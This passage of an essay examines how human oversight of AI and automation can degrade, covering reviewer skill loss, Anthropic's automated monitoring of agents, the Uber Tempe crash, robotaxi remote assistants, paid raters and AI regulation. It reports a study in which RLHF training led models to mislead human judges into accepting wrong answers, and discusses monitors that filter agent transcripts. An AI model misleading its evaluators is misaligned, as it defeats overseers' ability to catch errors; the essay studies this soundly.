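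The evidence that people lose skill is thinner. Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the claim for people learning something new, and the case of the accounting firm that gave up its software supports it for people who had relied on a machine for years. But later studies of endoscopists did not confirm the decline seen in Poland. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on users' own reports and on early evidence that people who wrote essays with AI had weaker brain connectivity. The connectivity evidence is of little use for judging whether a programmer can find a bug.

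They present the training loop as a possibility. They cite research showing that users prefer and trust AI models that agree with them too readily, which makes the loop plausible, but they give no example of an agent that became harder to supervise this way.

In most of Mitchell and colleagues' account, people lose skill because they have stopped doing the work themselves, so their summary, "oversight degrades the overseer", is slightly misleading. Checking someone else's work may even preserve some skill. If so, a programmer who reviews agents' work four days a week and writes code on the fifth might stay competent. Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose regular work without AI as one remedy.

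Several of their other remedies would change the software. Users could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it does not sway them. The agent could present each logical unit of work once it is complete, instead of interrupting at every step, and ask for an explicit check only before actions with serious consequences.

Mitchell and colleagues want employers to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and keep anyone who benefits from an agent's work from approving it. They also want employers to drop targets that reward volume, like the one at He's company. An employer could test whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The count would also answer the question left open by a flat revert rate.

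These remedies have drawbacks, some of which the paper acknowledges. Timing reviewers and testing them with planted errors is a form of surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge staff. Users may also dislike software that makes them stop and think. Much of the supporting research is about other kinds of automation, so researchers still have to show that the remedies work for people who supervise AI agents.

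Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns pages for someone to read, whereas an agent acts. They also doubt that better explanations from the agent will be enough, since users rarely study explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one.

### Fewer places for beginners

The apprentice tailors Lave and Wenger described began with hems and buttons. New programmers have often started with small, well-defined jobs too, such as fixing a broken on-screen button, and agents now do many of these. If employers therefore hire fewer beginners, there will be fewer experienced people to supervise agents in ten years, even if nobody working today loses any skill.

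At Anthropic, the share of junior people among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* also reports on an April survey of managers. AI had led roughly one in three of those in machine learning to cut back on hiring, and about one in five of those in software engineering.

Anthropic may not have hired fewer beginners even though their share fell, because the company tripled in size in a year. If it had hired 100 technical people in the earlier period and 300 in the later one, 27% and 9% would both come to 27 beginners. However, advertisements for junior posts fell sharply after December 2025. According to the study, two of whose authors are economists at Anthropic, the whole change cannot be attributed to AI, because the company was also growing and reorganising as it adopted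 agents.

The usual evidence for the wider labour market comes from American payroll records analysed by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they estimated that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Their August 2026 update found no widespread displacement of workers, but the gap for young people remained.

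Remote work could also explain the gap. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, where a beginner cannot easily watch a colleague or ask a quick question, so employers may prefer people who need no training. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023) that software engineers who sat near their teammates got more comments on their code, an advantage that shrank when offices closed during the pandemic.

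Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported in 2025 that the gap did not come only from computer jobs or from jobs open to remote work. This is evidence that remote work does not explain the whole gap, though it may explain part of it. The remedy depends on the cause, because bringing beginners back to the office will not help much if agents have taken the tasks that beginners used to learn on.

Some employers are looking for other ways to teach. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* describes a report Anthropic published in November 2026, for which it interviewed 58 of its customers. About two-thirds said they had reduced hiring because of AI, although ten said they had hired more. At one law firm, junior lawyers were getting less practice because AI wrote some first drafts, so the firm now has them correct those drafts with a senior lawyer. They may learn more from this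 than from drafting alone, if the senior lawyer has time to explain the corrections.

Experienced staff may miss those exchanges too. One Anthropic employee recalled that asking a colleague for help with a script used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster but creates no such debt. Another employee said that on good days it was hard not to think "nothing I do matters", and that when things broke, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, so we can't tell how common these feelings are. But the second employee describes losing both pride and understanding, and a survey of output would measure neither.

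### What AI reviewers and experience can add

AI can help people check agents' work. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before anyone merges it. When the company ran this review on older code, it estimated that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs, so Claude's review clearly adds something to theirs. But because the exercise covered only bugs that people had missed, it could not show how often Claude would miss bugs that people catch.

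Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its agents. About 30,000 of them were working at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a person, as Raj reports.

No staff could read everything that 30,000 agents do, so they need a filter like this one. But people who see only those 50 cases will mostly learn about failures that the filter already detects, and they depend on it much as endoscopists may come to depend on the boxes on the screen. Also reading a few randomly chosen transcripts would give them some chance of finding other kinds of failure.

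Supervisors may also develop a new kind of tacit knowledge, a feel for when an agent is likely to go wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is plenty of time to learn how it behaves. At He's company, developers' output kept rising the longer they used AI, so they were probably learning something about how to direct it. Managers' output rose most, which suggests that agents had led some supervisors to write code again. But higher output doesn't show that supervisors notice more mistakes, and a feel for how one model behaves may be less useful with the next.

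Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. The company sees this as evidence that Claude has improved, and it probably has. Mitchell and colleagues would want to rule out another explanation, that people have stopped objecting. Planting errors in Claude's work could distinguish between the two explanations, because staff who still pay attention would keep catching them.

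No study has yet followed the same overseers for several years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data show people using skills they already have, and cannot show whether they are forming new ones. A long study would need to test people regularly without AI, which is hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers gave stricter instructions for the second pilot, but about a quarter still used it. They got reliable results only after they switched recruitment platforms and recorded everyone's screen.

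## AI oversight done by contractors and hired evaluators

Anthropic employs the engineers who check its agents' work, but many other people who watch, assist or grade AI systems work for suppliers or on short contracts. Railtrack outsourced its track maintenance and was left with too few staff who could judge the work. Whether the same is happening to AI companies depends on what work they have outsourced and who can still tell good oversight from bad.

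### One operator instead of two

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

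Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel and replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet. This change let Uber run more test cars, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague who might spot a hazard or notice that she wasn't watching.

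The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for nearly a third of the trip, including about five of the six seconds before the crash. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it.

She had not lost any skill. She had completed at least three weeks of training, had covered the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and had received a reward for her performance in late 2017. The investigators ruled out her driving experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. They blamed automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. This tendency is closely related to automation bias. More driving practice would not have prevented it, and 73 trips on the same route may have made it worse.

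If a second person had also looked away a third of the time, independently of the first, both would have been looking away at once about a ninth of the time. Real pairs are not independent, because each person may leave the watching to the other. But having a colleague in the next seat would also deter most people from streaming a television show.

Uber employed its operators directly, so contracting out can't explain the crash. The company had a camera pointing at each operator and could have used the videos to check how well operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely reviewed them, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

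As at Amagasaki, an automatic brake might have prevented the death. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements. After the crash, Uber fixed the interference and kept Volvo's braking on. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

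### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxis now carry passengers without a driver, but people still help them from a distance. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. The car's software then accepts or rejects the advice. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about these assistants. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries.

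| Company | Where assistants work | Who employs or supervises them | Training and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Own employees | Courses, shadowing and supervised practice; 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Own employees | Multi-day course, simulations and supervised work with live vehicles; shifts under 8 hours |
| Motional | Nevada | Supervisors on site | About 60 days of training |
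| Nuro | United States | Not specified | Qualification programme; few details |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Own employees | Classroom, driving and simulated cases; about 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Outside firms help supervise the Philippine staff | A test for each type of request, retraining every six months; 9-hour shifts |
| Zoox | United States | Not specified | Regular tests and audits; few details |

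The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their assistants step in. Waymo does publish figures that put an upper limit on the time its assistants spend per ride. Its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 hours of staffing a week, or less than two minutes per ride. The true figure must be lower, because assistants are sometimes idle and some deal with collisions and the police. The cars clearly do most of the driving, but two minutes would still be enough for assistants to answer several short questions on an average ride.

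Waymo's arrangement is the closest to contracted track maintenance. About half of its assistants are in the Philippines, where Waymo oversees them through what its letter calls "vendor partners". But Waymo has kept much of what Railtrack gave up. Its most experienced assistants, who handle collisions and other complex events, all work in the United States. It also records every exchange between an assistant and a car, and reviews a sample for correctness. It can therefore detect when a supplier's staff are getting worse, if the reviewers can recognise a wrong answer.

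Waymo also hired TÜV SÜD, a certification firm, to audit the programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one site and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but not about how often assistants are wrong.

An assistant made a serious error in January 2026, after a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Markey's office cited the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and asked whether the assistant had an American driving licence, which Waymo does not require of its staff in the Philippines. But the NTSB found that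 the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so offshoring was probably not to blame.

The assistant may have misread the image, hurried or misunderstood the question. Human drivers at the scene did no better, since six vehicles in all passed the bus. Waymo's cars were also already known to have trouble with stopped school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had issued a recall the month before, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes.

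Waymo's assistants have little chance to build the local knowledge that railway signallers rely on. After each answer they return to a pool, and their next question may come from a car in another city. The track workers whom contractors moved from job to job had a similar problem. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings predicts that Washington's motorcades, protests and road closures will halt robotaxis. Someone who knew the city might recognise at once why a street was shut. But an assistant who takes questions from many cities may see more odd situations in a month than a local driver sees in years. Waymo could test whether local knowledge or broader experience matters more by comparing the error rates of assistants who specialise in one city with those of assistants who don't.

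The work also gets harder as the cars improve. According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its requests in 2022, but the share has fallen to about 6% because the cars now get round them better. As Bainbridge would have predicted, the awkward cases remain, so a new assistant has fewer easy ones to learn on, though simulations can replace some of them. Mistakes also matter more once nobody in the car can correct them. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reports that Motional began driverless rides for the public in Las Vegas in December 2026.

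### Paid raters

AI developers also pay people, called raters or annotators, to make large numbers of judgements. Raters label text and images, or pick the better of two answers from a model, and developers use these judgements to train the model. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes using about 40 contractors in this way. The contractors agreed with one another in roughly 73% of comparisons.

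That level of agreement makes the work hard to specify in a contract. A buyer can count how many answers a rater has compared, but when two raters disagree, it can't easily tell whether one was careless or the other noticed something the first missed. If the buyer scores raters by how often they match the majority, it will penalise a rater who spots a factual error that the other four missed.

Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME that OpenAI paid a contractor, Sama, $12.50 an hour for Kenyan workers to label violent and sexual text, and that the workers took home less than $2 an hour. Three of them said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which at 250 leaves about two minutes for each. Sama put the figure at 70, which leaves nearly eight minutes. Sama ended the work eight months early. Alba (2023) reported in Bloomberg that contractors who checked answers from Google's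 chatbot sometimes had three minutes for each task.

Rollet (2024) reported in TechCrunch that raters working on Google's Gemini model through the contractor GlobalLogic had been allowed to skip questions outside their knowledge, such as specialised medical ones. New instructions told them to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, which may not require a specialist. The following year, WIRED reported that more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions.

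These reports rely heavily on workers with grievances, and they do not measure whether anyone's judgement got worse. A few experiments come closer to measuring this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct, then trained the model to produce answers that people would approve and repeated the test. The model was no more accurate after training, but people accepted its incorrect answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

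The experiment supports Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that training an AI system on tired people's approval could make it harder to supervise. But the experiment used small models, and because it did not compare hurried judges with unhurried ones, it can't show how much of the problem came from the time limit.

Raters may also use a machine in place of their own judgement. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 online workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% of the summaries came from a language model. A developer that pays for human checks may therefore unknowingly receive a language model's output instead.

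Better pay alone may not fix this. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts found that online workers did more tasks when paid more, but did them no more accurately. Cheap labour can also be good enough. In *Cheap and Fast, But Is It Good?* (2008), Snow and colleagues found that the average rating from about four untrained people matched an expert's when the task was to judge the emotion in a headline. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a convincing mistake that all four people believe.

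Developers can remain informed customers by including questions their own experts can answer in the work they give contractors. This works well for tasks those experts can still do, but is weakest for specialised questions that nobody at the developer can answer.

Rating also differs from track maintenance because most rating jobs are new, so outsourcing them seldom broke up an in-house trade. The more likely loss is knowledge that never reaches the developer. A rater who sees the same odd failure for three weeks may have no way to report it except a form with two buttons, and she takes that knowledge with her when her contract ends.

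### Outside evaluators and auditors

Some developers let outside organisations test their models for dangerous abilities before or after release. The evaluators include METR, a non-profit research group in California, and the AI Security Institute, part of the British government. Unlike Railtrack, the developers have not handed over the work, because they still run their own tests, so the evaluator rather than the developer is at risk of being uninformed.

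METR's *Details about METR's Evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) shows how much an evaluator can depend on the developer. METR ran its own tests on the model, but it also asked OpenAI to confirm a list of statements about the model's training and testing that METR could not check from outside. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. METR's reliance on OpenAI's statements resembles NASA's change to "insight", in which NASA engineers reviewed a contractor's data instead of inspecting the hardware, except that METR was never in charge of the model.

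Time also limits safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both may be true, but automated tests cover only problems that someone has already thought of.

Expertise is therefore divided among developers, outside evaluators and governments. The developer knows how it built the model and what went wrong in training. An evaluator that tests several companies' models can compare them, much as a specialist in cables might have recognised a danger that Carris missed. A government institute with its own testers can check claims without relying entirely on either. But much of the practical knowledge of training advanced models comes from working at the companies that train them, as METR's founder, Beth Barnes,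 had done at OpenAI. Outside evaluators may stay competent only as long as they keep recruiting people with this experience, and they must compete with employers that pay far more.

Who pays for an evaluation also matters, because a developer that hires an evaluator decides what to test and whether to hire the same firm again. The public relies on the result but has no say in the contract. Several developers traced incidents in 2026 to misconfigured tests, some of which an outside firm ran, but this does not by itself show that anyone had lost expertise.

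### Oversight as a job

If oversight is dull and hurried, even experts may do it badly. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with small groups of psychologists and computer scientists. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system was likely to make, or to focus on borderline marks where their judgement made a difference to a student.

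The participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, understand how the system reached its marks, contribute something useful and talk to other overseers. Faas and colleagues connected these wishes to an established model of good work, which includes variety, feedback, control over one's work, contact with other people and manageable demands. From this they drew up twelve considerations for designers of overseers' software.

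By this standard, a remote assistant's job looks mixed. Waymo gives its assistants monthly coaching based on samples of their answers, which is more feedback than most track patrollers got. But its cars resolve most requests for help on their own before an assistant replies, so much of the work may feel pointless. Raters seem worse off, since many never learn whether a developer used their judgement. The workshops were short and explored what people wanted, so they can't show that overseers with more satisfying jobs catch more errors.

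*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader framework that treats oversight as a deliberate activity with several levels. Employers must assign particular people to it, train them and give them time to do it. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report, a developer might look for a gradual decline across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might require the developer to retrain the system. Each level requires different knowledge, and somebody has to make sure that problems found at one level are reported to the others.

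Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. When they applied their framework to hiring, they found that two overseers might each assume the other was responsible. This qualifies the lesson of Tempe, because a second person helps only if both know what they are supposed to watch. The framework is a way to plan oversight and find gaps in it, but nobody has yet shown that organisations using it have fewer failures. Two of the researchers, Markus Langer and Anna Maria Feit, also worked on the workshop study, so the papers' shared emphasis on motivation is not independent agreement.

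### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two people with these qualifications must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

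These duties were to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The two articles give an employer a reason to train its overseers, but they do not specify how to measure competence or require anyone to keep practising without the AI. A hospital could comply on the first day and have much less capable overseers ten years later. The articles also largely do not apply to the workers described here, because separate European rules govern most vehicle safety, and raters and outside evaluators mostly do their work before an organisation starts using a system.

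American states have focused on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and provides for an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

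New York City's experience shows why such an office needs its own experts. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. The city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one that appeared to be breaking the law. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17 possible violations. The law created a market for audits but did not ensure that the city could judge whether employers were complying.

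None of these laws guarantees an informed customer. The New York office has the best chance of becoming one, if it hires people who have tested advanced models themselves and gives them enough access to repeat some of a developer's tests. If it only collects developers' documents, it will understand the models little better than Railtrack understood its rails.
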